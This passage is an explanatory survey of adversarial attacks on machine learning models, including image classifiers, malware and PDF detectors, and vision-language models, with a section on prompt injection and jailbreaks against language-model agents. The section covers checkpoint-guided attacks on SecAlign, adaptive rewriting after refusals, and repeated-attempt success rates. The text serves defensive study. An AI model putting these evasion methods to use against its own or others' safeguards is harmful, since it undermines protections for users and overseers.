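A defence can also make the attack fail by hiding the gradient. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel to one of a few values before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. But larger changes can still alter the rounded values, and the classifier may be as vulnerable to them as it was before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation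 when calculating the gradient.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made many defences look stronger than they were. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, therefore restricts what developers can submit. A defence must generally have non-zero gradients, and it can't use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. The leaderboard makes exceptions for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

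### Training on adversarial examples

The most successful defence does not hide the gradient. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a contest between two searches:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

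The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the permitted change δ that increases the loss most. The developer looks for the parameters θ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the training examples. The developer can't find the worst change exactly, so they use an attack such as PGD to approximate it.

The choice of attack matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their one-step method, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the permitted changes were large, networks trained this way learned to handle only one kind of altered image and had no resistance to PGD.

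Training against PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. All three attacks used the same knowledge, but the stronger ones took more steps. Mądry and colleagues also ran the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of the network and tested the original on the altered images. Its accuracy was 64.2%, so using the original's actual parameters lowered accuracy by about 14 more percentage points.

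Models have improved a good deal since then. RobustBench reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack alters them to produce any wrong answer.

| Dataset and model | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
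| CIFAR-100, most robust | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An attacker who has the parameters succeeds every time against an undefended model. Against the most robust CIFAR-10 model, the attacker turns about 21% of otherwise correct answers into wrong ones. Models are much less robust on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories instead of ten. The ImageNet figures come from tests in which the attacker can change each pixel only half as much as in the CIFAR tests.

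The newest entries date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted. The record itself is also a little uncertain, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for a CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists at 73.10%.

Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The table doesn't show this for ImageNet because the most robust model has a more powerful architecture than the standard one. When Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images. A developer who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the added robustness isn't worth the lost accuracy.

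The protection is also specific to the kind of change the model saw in training. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a malware detector with PGD and succeeded 100% of the time. Adversarial training cut the success rate to as little as 3.2%, but it gave no protection against MalGuise, a black-box attack that rewrites parts of the program while keeping it functional.

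MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time against the undefended detector, compared with 100% for PGD, but this gap can't be attributed to knowledge of the parameters alone, because the PGD attacker also had an unrealistic capability. PGD altered the numbers that the detector calculates from a program, not the program itself, and there may be no working malware that produces those numbers.

### When the input is text

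PGD makes slight changes to an input, which isn't possible with text. An attacker can replace "cat" with "dog" but can't make it 1% more like "dog". A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the attacker can still calculate a gradient. But the gradient predicts the effect of changing those numbers slightly, and swapping one token for another changes them a lot. The usual white-box attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model to see which ones work.

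The shortlist may not be much better than chance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested attacks on agents, language models that can take actions such as sending emails, and gradients appeared to add little over random search. If that holds more generally, the parameters of a language model help an attacker less than those of an image classifier. The attacker can still use them to run a private copy as often as their hardware permits, without anyone noticing or closing their account.

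White-box attacks on language models can be very successful, depending on the search method. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. The main test used a harmless hidden instruction to print a particular word. A standard gradient-based attack succeeded only 6% of the time against Llama-3-8B defended with SecAlign.

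The attack then used checkpoints, which are copies of the model that a developer saves during training. It began with the early copies, which had learned little of the defence and were easy to attack, and used each solution as a starting point for the next, slightly stronger copy. Against the finished SecAlign model, it succeeded up to 96% of the time. Running the attack for more steps without the checkpoints barely helped.

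An outside attacker would not normally have a developer's checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues constructed approximate ones from the published weights of the original and defended models. The attack then succeeded in 90% of 20 attempts. Anyone who downloaded both models could have done the same, so the 6% figure was due more to a poor search than to a lack of information.

*Claudini* (2026) provides similar evidence from a larger model, which has 70 billion parameters and a related defence. The best earlier automated methods succeeded at prompt injection 82% of the time. AI agents then wrote new search algorithms, mostly by recombining and tuning existing ones, and the best of these succeeded in all 50 test cases with the same access to the model.

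### What a white-box test can show

An attacker who has the parameters can run the model privately and try anything that a black-box attacker could, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack under the same limits. Developers therefore use white-box tests to estimate the worst case, even for models whose parameters they intend to keep secret.

However, developers can only test the attacks they know, and a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit for those test images. The 73.71% on CIFAR-10 can fall if somebody finds a better attack, but further testing can't raise it, because each successful attack has already proved a weakness. RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks for this reason and aims to show the best known result for each model.

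AutoAttack includes a black-box attack alongside its white-box ones, which helps check their results. If the black-box attack succeeds on an image where the white-box attacks failed, those attacks missed an adversarial example, perhaps because the defence masks its gradients.

Only a mathematical proof can rule out every attack, and only within stated limits. For example, a proof that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel will alter an image's label does not apply to a sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more.

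Without such a proof, a developer can make the test harder to pass by giving the tester more information than any likely attacker would have. Yang and colleagues recommend giving the tester checkpoints, which the developer already has. Standard attacks had reported low or near-zero success rates against the two defences they studied. After they first released their results, other researchers broke the same defences without checkpoints.

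## How much can an attacker do with queries alone?

An attacker who can't download a model may still be able to query it, and every answer contains some information about the model's parameters. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees numerical scores, such as the probability of each label. In a label-based (or decision-based) attack, the attacker sees only the final answer.

An attacker who sees only scores, and doesn't know the sign of any weight, can still beat the 100-feature malware detector, whose weights are each +0.1 or −0.1. The attacker queries the unchanged file, which scores 0.5, then raises one feature by 0.1 and queries again. A score of 0.51 means that feature's weight is positive, and 0.49 means it is negative. Testing every feature this way takes 101 queries, including the first. The attacker can then make the same hundred changes as someone who had the parameters, and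 the file passes with a score of −0.5.

If the detector returned only labels, it would return "malicious" for all 101 queries, because 0.49 and 0.51 are both above zero. The attacker first has to find the decision boundary, where the label changes. Suppose they also have a harmless file that scores −0.5, and that features can take any value between those in the two files. They query an equal mixture of the files, see which side of the boundary it falls on, and keep halving the remaining interval. After seven queries, they have a mixture that scores less than 0.01 but is still labeled malicious. Lowering one of its features by 0.1 changes the label if that feature's weight is positive, but not if it is negative. The attacker needs 107 queries in total, only six more than with scores.

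Neural networks take more work because the signs an attacker finds at one point may be wrong at another. The attacker therefore has to keep measuring as the input changes. Images also have far more than 100 features.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

The method of changing one feature at a time is called finite differences. To estimate how the score f responds to pixel value i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two scores:

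$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) avoided most of these queries by measuring a small batch of values at a time, changing those values immediately, and concentrating on the pixels that seemed to matter most.

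Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once instead. Their attack draws a random pattern u, with one number per pixel value. It adds a faint copy of the pattern to the image and queries the model, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. If adding the pattern makes the attacker's chosen label more probable than subtracting it does, the pattern points at least partly in a useful direction. The attack weights each pattern by the difference it made and averages the results:

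$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[P(x + \sigma u_i) - P(x - \sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

P is the probability of the chosen label, σ is the strength of the pattern and n is the number of patterns. Most of each pattern is irrelevant, but the irrelevant parts are random and tend to cancel out. The attack then takes a PGD step, as a white-box attacker would, and repeats the process with new patterns.

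Ilyas and colleagues based each gradient estimate on about 50 altered images, less than a ten-thousandth of the number that full finite differences would need. These estimates are crude, but an attacker doesn't need the sign of every gradient component to be right. The attack made an ImageNet classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images.

The attack also worked, though it needed more queries, when the classifier returned only its top label and that label's score. The attacker can't see the probability of "dog" for a photograph of skiers unless "dog" is the top label, so the attack starts with a photograph of a dog and gradually blends in the skiers while keeping "dog" on top. Ilyas and colleagues used a version of this method on Google's commercial image-recognition service, which labelled a picture of skiers as a dog.

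An attacker who sees no scores can still estimate the score of a chosen label by querying many slightly altered copies of an image and counting how often that label comes up. The more often it does, the higher its score probably is. The drawback is that each estimate takes dozens of queries.

### Following the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced a more direct way to use labels. Its Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as random noise, and makes it look more and more like the original. Most attacks instead start with the original image and change it until the model gets it wrong. At each step, the Boundary Attack moves the image a short distance in a random direction and then slightly towards the original. If the model's label still differs from the original's, the attack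 keeps the new image. Otherwise it discards the step and tries another.

The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients, so hiding them doesn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tested it on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. The attack fooled the defended networks with changes to the input not much larger than those it needed without the defence.

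The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it discards. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. It finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the current image and the original.
2. It tries many small random changes there. It adds up the changes that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the right one, which yields an estimate of the gradient's direction.
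3. It takes a large step in that direction, halving the step if necessary until the label is wrong, and returns to the first stage.

The second stage works only near the boundary. Further away, nearly all small changes produce the same label, so the attacker can't tell good directions from bad ones. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of the altered images were within 8/255 of their originals after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to do as well.

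### How the number of queries has fallen

A later label-based attack, RayS, searches for the signs directly. It first guesses whether to brighten or darken each pixel value, then reverses the guess for one rectangle at a time and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr measured the efficiency of RayS and several older attacks in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023).

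The score-based attack in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) saves queries by training a very small network to predict how the target will respond to a change to an image. The attack practises on this network between queries, so it makes more use of each response. The figures below are for ImageNet classifiers without a defence, and all are medians except the first, which is an average.

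| Tested by | Attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Label | Any wrong label | About 1,200,000 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | One chosen label | 11,550 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | One chosen label | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label | One chosen label | 2,700,000 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 (HopSkipJump) | Label | Any wrong label | 3,591 |
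| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 (RayS) | Label | Any wrong label | 328 |
| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | All scores | Any wrong label | 66 |

The progress is somewhat smaller than the numbers suggest. Brendel and colleagues kept querying until they could hardly shrink the change any further, but the change became imperceptible after far fewer queries. The 2018 and 2026 attacks faced the same type of network with the same limit on each pixel, but the 2018 attacks had the harder goal. Hiding the scores seems to protect a model less than it used to. In 2018 it multiplied the number of queries by more than 200, whereas the query counts of RayS and the 2026 attack differ only by a factor of five, although RayS had to make smaller changes.

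Some recent attacks need very few queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average of 2.19 queries per image for its own attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier, compared with 207 for RayS. An attacker can learn very little about a network from two queries, so they must get most of their information elsewhere, typically from a surrogate model.

Adversarial training reduces an attacker's success much more than hiding the parameters does. Krone and colleagues' attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier succeeded on every image, with a median of 50 queries. Against one of the top models on RobustBench, the same attack succeeded on only 18% of images, with up to 10,000 queries for each. PGD, a white-box attack that uses the parameters, also succeeded on 18% with up to 10,000 steps. PGD was faster but had no other obvious advantage, although a test on only 100 images could have missed a difference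 of several percentage points.

A limit of 10,000 queries may also be too low for attacks on robust models. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) allowed a million queries against an adversarially trained digit classifier, the same limit as in earlier work.

Even when they can see a detector's scores, malware authors have less freedom than people who alter images, because the program still has to run. MalGuise, the black-box attack that Li and colleagues tested, inserts do-nothing instructions where the program calls a function, using the detector's scores to choose the best places. Training the detector on MalGuise's output cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%.

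### What makes queries costly

Ilyas and colleagues cited a commercial image filter that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, their score-based attack would cost about $28 per image and their label-based attack about $6,500. Services also limit the rate of queries. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, the label-based attack's 2.7 million queries would take 25 hours.

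Neither limit would do much to stop an attack that needs a few hundred queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the real cost lies in the queries that set off an alarm. If someone uploads a forbidden image to a social network and the filter catches it, the network may suspend their account. An ordinary holiday photograph costs them almost nothing. They therefore count the two separately:

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

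Q is a number of queries, c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a query that the filter flags. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flagged query costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

By this measure, a score-based attack can be worse for the attacker than a label-based one. All 101 of the malware author's queries come back as "malicious" in the score-based version, but only about half do in the label-based version, because there the author works at the decision boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that many security systems return scores.

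The label-based attacks they tested were also conspicuous, with 50% to 84% of queries flagged, partly because of how such attacks search for the boundary. If there are 1,000 possible positions between a harmless image and a forbidden one, repeated halving finds the boundary in about ten queries, but roughly half of them land on the forbidden side and are flagged. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one position at a time may need hundreds of queries, but only the last is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move in strides of about 32 positions until the filter flags one, then go back and check the last stride position by position. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

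Debenedetti and colleagues adapted RayS in this way and tried it on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original attack needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The stealthier version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. The altered images looked noticeably different but still showed the same content. This detector didn't penalise flagged queries, but Meta at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under such rules, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the stealthier one about 12.

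That is a nuisance for the attacker, but people do buy accounts in bulk. Stealth helps less with attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the largest change to any pixel. Debenedetti and colleagues' stealthiest version of these attacks cut flagged queries by less than half and made at least 350 times as many queries overall.

A service can also detect the attack from the queries themselves, since few honest users send hundreds of nearly identical images. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that a service could treat such a series as fraud. Debenedetti and colleagues don't try to evade such detection, and moving towards the boundary in small steps probably makes detection easier because it produces more near-copies. The attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, as the companies that copied Claude did, and the service would then have to compare queries from different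 users.

None of these obstacles protects a detector that runs offline on the attacker's own computer, because the attacker can query it for as long as they like without the developer finding out.

### Repeated attempts on language models

Attackers can also use a language model's answers to improve an attack. *FlipJev* (2026) tested an automated search for text that would reverse the decisions of a model called Jev. On a task that involved reading emails, 11 of 28 searches (39%) succeeded, after a median of 1,287 queries. Each search had a limit of 2,000 queries, which took about two minutes. The success rate was still rising at that limit, so the 39% figure depends partly on the limit chosen.

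Other attacks on language models take few queries when they succeed. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tried to jailbreak leading models with fixed templates, such as encoded text and role-play. About 50,000 attempts on each model succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from adaptive attacks, in which another model rewrote the request after each refusal. These jailbreaks usually worked within one or two rewrites.

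It is tempting to calculate the effect of repetition from the success rate of one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 87% after 200. By this reasoning, an attacker who keeps trying is very likely to exploit almost any weakness eventually.

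Repeating an attack helps the attacker less than it would if attempts were independent, as Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and would be practically certain to succeed within 200. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

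The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. As an invented example, suppose that one task in five is impossible to attack and that each attempt on the other four has a 22% chance of success. The average success rate is then about 18% for one attempt and 80% for 200, close to what Anthropic found. In general, for a given average success rate on one attempt, the more the tasks differ, the less an attacker gains from repetition. Adapting can increase that gain, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance the next time.

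The setting mattered more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even though it had no safeguards.

Later models have done better on some tests. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that analysed Anthropic's June system card, put the success rate of adaptive prompt injection in coding at 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The test involved 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models in Anthropic's agent tests, so resistance to hidden instructions doesn't guarantee resistance to a malicious user.

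The risk implied by small percentages like these depends on what they count. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeds, even an attacker who makes all 200 attempts rarely succeeds.

An attacker can make many queries for little money. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt that uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost less than four cents, and 200 of them about $7. Someone planning to attack another person's email assistant could practise on their own account with the same assistant, at the risk of losing that account, and then send the victim a single email with the version that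 worked.

An attacker may also prefer to target many people once each. If a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of working on a randomly chosen assistant, sending it to 1,000 assistants will hijack ten on average. That average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but if they all depend on the same weakness, the attacker may hijack none most of the time and hundreds on rare occasions.

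## When does an attack built on one model work on another?

An attacker who can't see inside a target model can build an attack on a surrogate model of their own and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The attacker knows the surrogate's parameters, so they can use any white-box method on it, and they don't have to query the target until the attack is ready.

The malware detector with 100 features shows how good a surrogate has to be. The attacker reads the sign of each weight from the surrogate and changes all hundred features accordingly. Each sign that matches the detector's lowers the file's score by 0.01, and each sign that doesn't match raises it by 0.01. If *a* is the share of signs that match, the score falls by

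$$100 \times 0.01 \times (2a - 1) = 2a - 1$$

As before, getting 80% of the signs right lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.5 to -0.1, which is enough to evade the detector. Getting 70% right lowers it by only 0.4, to 0.1, and the detector still flags the file.

The attacker can't tell these two cases apart by testing the file on the surrogate, because every change was chosen to lower the surrogate's score. If the surrogate gave the original file a score of 0.5, it gives the altered file −0.5 in both cases. An attacker who suspects that the surrogate is poor could make larger changes. With a surrogate that has 70% of the signs right, changing each feature by 0.15 instead of 0.1 also lowers the target's score by 0.6, but the larger changes may break the malware.

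Two models can have similar weights without sharing any training data. If apps that ask for permission to send text messages are usually malicious, any detector trained on a large enough sample of apps will probably give that permission a positive weight. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for why attacks transfer in 2014, arguing that models learn similar functions when they learn the same task. A weight that reflects a chance pattern in one training set is less likely to appear in another model.

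Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that an attacker who knows more about Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, can estimate its weights more reliably and therefore has to change fewer features of the app.

### Malicious PDF files

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker builds it on a surrogate instead of the target model. The target classifiers detected malicious PDF files by counting about 100 keywords, which mark features such as comments, page layouts and embedded code. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object from a PDF can easily corrupt the file.

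An attacker with perfect knowledge had the trained classifier and, when it was linear, almost always got past it by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with limited knowledge knew the type of classifier and which keywords it counted, but not its parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, got the target to label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels. Attacks built on this surrogate were only slightly less successful than attacks with perfect knowledge.

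The linear classifier was an easy target because a few keywords mattered much more than the rest. The best attack adds the keyword that most strongly suggests a harmless file until that keyword's count reaches the limit, then adds the next strongest. A surrogate therefore needs only a few of its weights to be roughly correct.

Neural networks were harder to evade, even with perfect knowledge, because their output was nearly flat for many malicious files and the gradient gave the attacker little to follow. A surrogate has a further weakness. Its output means little for files unlike any in its training data, so an attack that wanders into such a region may work only on the surrogate. Biggio and colleagues dealt with both problems by making the file resemble known harmless files:

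$$\min_{x} \; \hat{g}(x) - \lambda \, \hat{p}(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

Here ĝ is the surrogate's score for how malicious the file looks, p̂ estimates how common such a file is among harmless ones, and λ sets the weight of the second term. This "mimicry" only slowed the attack against the linear classifier, but it greatly improved the attack against neural networks at both levels of knowledge. An attacker can collect harmless PDFs from the web, so in this case public information about ordinary files was more useful than the classifier's parameters alone.

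### When the attacker's own tests mislead

The attacker with limited knowledge still knew every feature that the PDF classifier used. Suciu and colleagues tested attackers who lacked this and other kinds of knowledge. Their target was a network that reads handwritten digits, and they used the attack that Papernot and colleagues had published in 2015. To hide features, they cropped the border from the attacker's images. The attacker trained a surrogate on the cropped images and altered those images, and the researchers restored the border before giving them to the target. The researchers compare this to attacking a self-driving car without knowing the angle of its camera.

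| Attacker's knowledge | Success on the attacker's model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of features hidden | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of features hidden | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate with one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate with narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 70% of the training data | 93% | 18% |

Most of these attackers would have thought they were doing better than the attacker who knew everything. Each row covers only 100 attempts, so the difference between 3% and 7% may be due to chance, but the fall from 80% is far too large to be.

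Hidden features explain only part of the fall in success. Success was already 20% or less when the attacker could see the whole image but had to use a different network or less training data. Hiding features as well reduced it to 3% or 7%. The attack itself may also have been poorly suited to transfer, because it stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the digit. The altered digit is then only just past the surrogate's boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify it correctly. Biggio and colleagues had advised attackers to aim for a high-confidence error instead.

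In earlier experiments, the same attack transferred more than 80% of the time. Suciu and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier attacker built up the surrogate's training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the target. A surrogate's accuracy on normal inputs is a poor guide to how well attacks built on it will transfer, because two networks can both read nearly every normal digit correctly and still respond differently to the same small change.

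Knowing the target's parameters helped little when the attacker could alter only a small part of the image. When the attacker could alter 18% of the image, the attack succeeded on the target 4% of the time. The success rate rose to 34% at 41% of the image and was back to 80% at 62%. The researchers simulated this limit by discarding changes outside the permitted area, so an attacker who knew the limit in advance might have done better.

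The same kinds of knowledge mattered differently for poisoning. Suciu and colleagues designed an attack called StingRay, which adds correctly labelled but slightly altered examples to the training data so that the finished model misclassifies one chosen item. Against Drebin, StingRay succeeded 50% of the time with full knowledge. When the attacker knew only 20% of the features, it succeeded 79% of the time on the attacker's own model but only 3% of the time on the real one. Against a classifier of small colour photographs, success was 70% with full knowledge and still 63% to 71% when part of each image was hidden. Keeping that classifier's architecture secret also made little difference, with success at 65% to 67%.

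Keeping features secret may therefore protect a malware detector well but do little for an image classifier. Secrecy is also easier to maintain for a malware detector, since everyone knows that an image classifier takes pixels as input.

### Comparing levels of knowledge

Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared published attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers according to what the attacker knew. All the attacks were untargeted.

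| What the attacker had | Number of attacks | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| The target's labels | 1 | 99.49% |
| The target's scores | 1 | 98.5% |
| Surrogate models only | 4 | 19.14% to 93.48% |
| The target's parameters | 4 | 95.56% to 100% |

The lowest figure for parameters is probably a misprint, because the detailed results for that attack give 98.56%, which also fits the performance score Fenaux and Kerschbaum calculated from it.

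An attacker who can query an undefended classifier evidently doesn't need its parameters to attack it. The label-based attack did better than some white-box attacks because it faced different limits, so the results aren't evidence that labels are more useful than parameters. The label-based attack restricted the total change to an image, while the score-based attack rearranged a limited number of pixels. Among the surrogate attacks, one could change every pixel by up to 10/256, another by up to 8/256, and a third could change 1,024 pixels by any amount. The limit for the fourth was not reported.

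The attacks were also tested on different networks, which greatly affects their average success rates. A surrogate attack called LGV succeeded 89.6% of the time against one network and 45.4% against another. The definition of success may also vary. The surrogate attack that succeeded 19.14% of the time was tested on a network that misclassifies about 30% of images without any attack, so that rate presumably includes only images that the network had first classified correctly.

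Comparing each method with itself is somewhat fairer. The BIA attack succeeded 97.8% of the time with the target's parameters and 93.5% with surrogates. LGV's success rate fell from 97.1% to 72.4%, and ATA's from 100% to 79.7%. The target networks still differed between the two versions of each attack, so these gaps of 4 to 25 percentage points are only rough estimates of how much knowing the parameters helps.

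All four surrogate attackers had the target's training data and training procedure. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training data are critical for transfer. They cite tests on CIFAR-10 in which an attack with the data succeeded 93% of the time and one without the data succeeded 47% of the time. But the two attacks used different algorithms, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum call the 47% result unreliable because that attack targeted a custom network. The digit experiments are better controlled because only the attacker's knowledge changed.

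None of the surrogate attacks on ImageNet was tested on a defended model, but one on CIFAR-10 was. It made ordinary networks misclassify 85% to 97% of images. A network defended with the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced misclassified only 21.6% under the attack and 12.9% without it.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones because the target model must make the same mistake as the surrogate. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the surrogate labels it "dog", but the target labels it "fox". The attack succeeds if any wrong label will do, but fails if the attacker needed "dog". The same change can make both models less likely to choose "cat" while pushing them toward different wrong labels. With a thousand possible labels, 999 count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a given targeted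 attack.

Targeted attacks also tend to need larger changes, even when the attacker has the target's parameters. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that recognise wireless devices by tiny signal distortions caused by hardware imperfections. In a white-box test with ten devices, an untargeted attack with a thousandth of the signal's power cut the network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. At the same power, a targeted attack made only 21.3% of transmissions look as if they came from the chosen device. Its success rate rose to 71.6% with about three times as much power, and to 98.9% with about a third of the signal's power.

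Ma and colleagues then used surrogates for untargeted attacks. Their attacker trained a different network on signals from other devices that used the same wireless protocol, and calculated a single disturbance to add to every transmission. This disturbance fooled one type of target 81.7% of the time. The attacker knew very little about the target but had an unusual capability, because the researchers added the disturbance directly to the network's input instead of broadcasting it.

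The success rate of these attacks levelled off at 90%, however strong the disturbance. At that point the network attributed every transmission to the same device. A tenth of the transmissions did come from that device, so they counted as failures. The attack had in effect become a targeted one, but with a target the attacker hadn't chosen. That would suit an attacker who only wants to cause confusion, but not one who needs to pass as a particular device.

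Ma and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between two related types of network, LSTMs and GRUs, with success rates close to the 90% ceiling. They attribute this to the networks' similar architecture, but similarity can't be the whole explanation. Attacks between two convolutional networks that differed by just two layers succeeded only 52% to 57% of the time. Attacks from those same networks on LSTMs succeeded 80% to 86% of the time, possibly because the LSTMs were easier to fool.

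### Targeted attacks on closed models

For several years, targeted attacks rarely transferred to commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changed this with a method called M-Attack. The attacker picks an ordinary source image and a target image, and tries to make a closed model describe the source as if it were the target.

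M-Attack's surrogates are three published versions of CLIP, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers representing its content. Images with similar content get similar lists. At each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop of each image and adjusts the source so that the two lists become more alike:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\left(f_j(\text{crop}(x + \delta)),\; f_j(\text{crop}(x_{\text{target}}))\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

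Each f is one surrogate, and the cosine is largest when two lists point in the same direction. The crops are meant to keep the attack from fitting the surrogates too closely. When Li, Zhao and colleagues matched whole images instead, the altered image scored as more similar to the target on the surrogates, but the attack transferred worst. Using several surrogates also helps prevent this overfitting, because a change that works on all three is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

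The researchers asked each commercial model to describe both images and used another language model to rate how similar the descriptions were, from 0 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 0.3.

| Largest change per pixel | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

As with the malware detector, larger changes can make up for an imperfect surrogate. But a rating above 0.3 is a lenient threshold for targeted success. Li, Zhao and colleagues also listed several keywords for each target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". With the largest permitted change, GPT-4o's description matched at least half of the keywords for 54% of the images, and all of them for only 13%. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) introduced a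 stronger successor to M-Attack and tried a threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, the new attack succeeded on GPT-4o 11.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for M-Attack.

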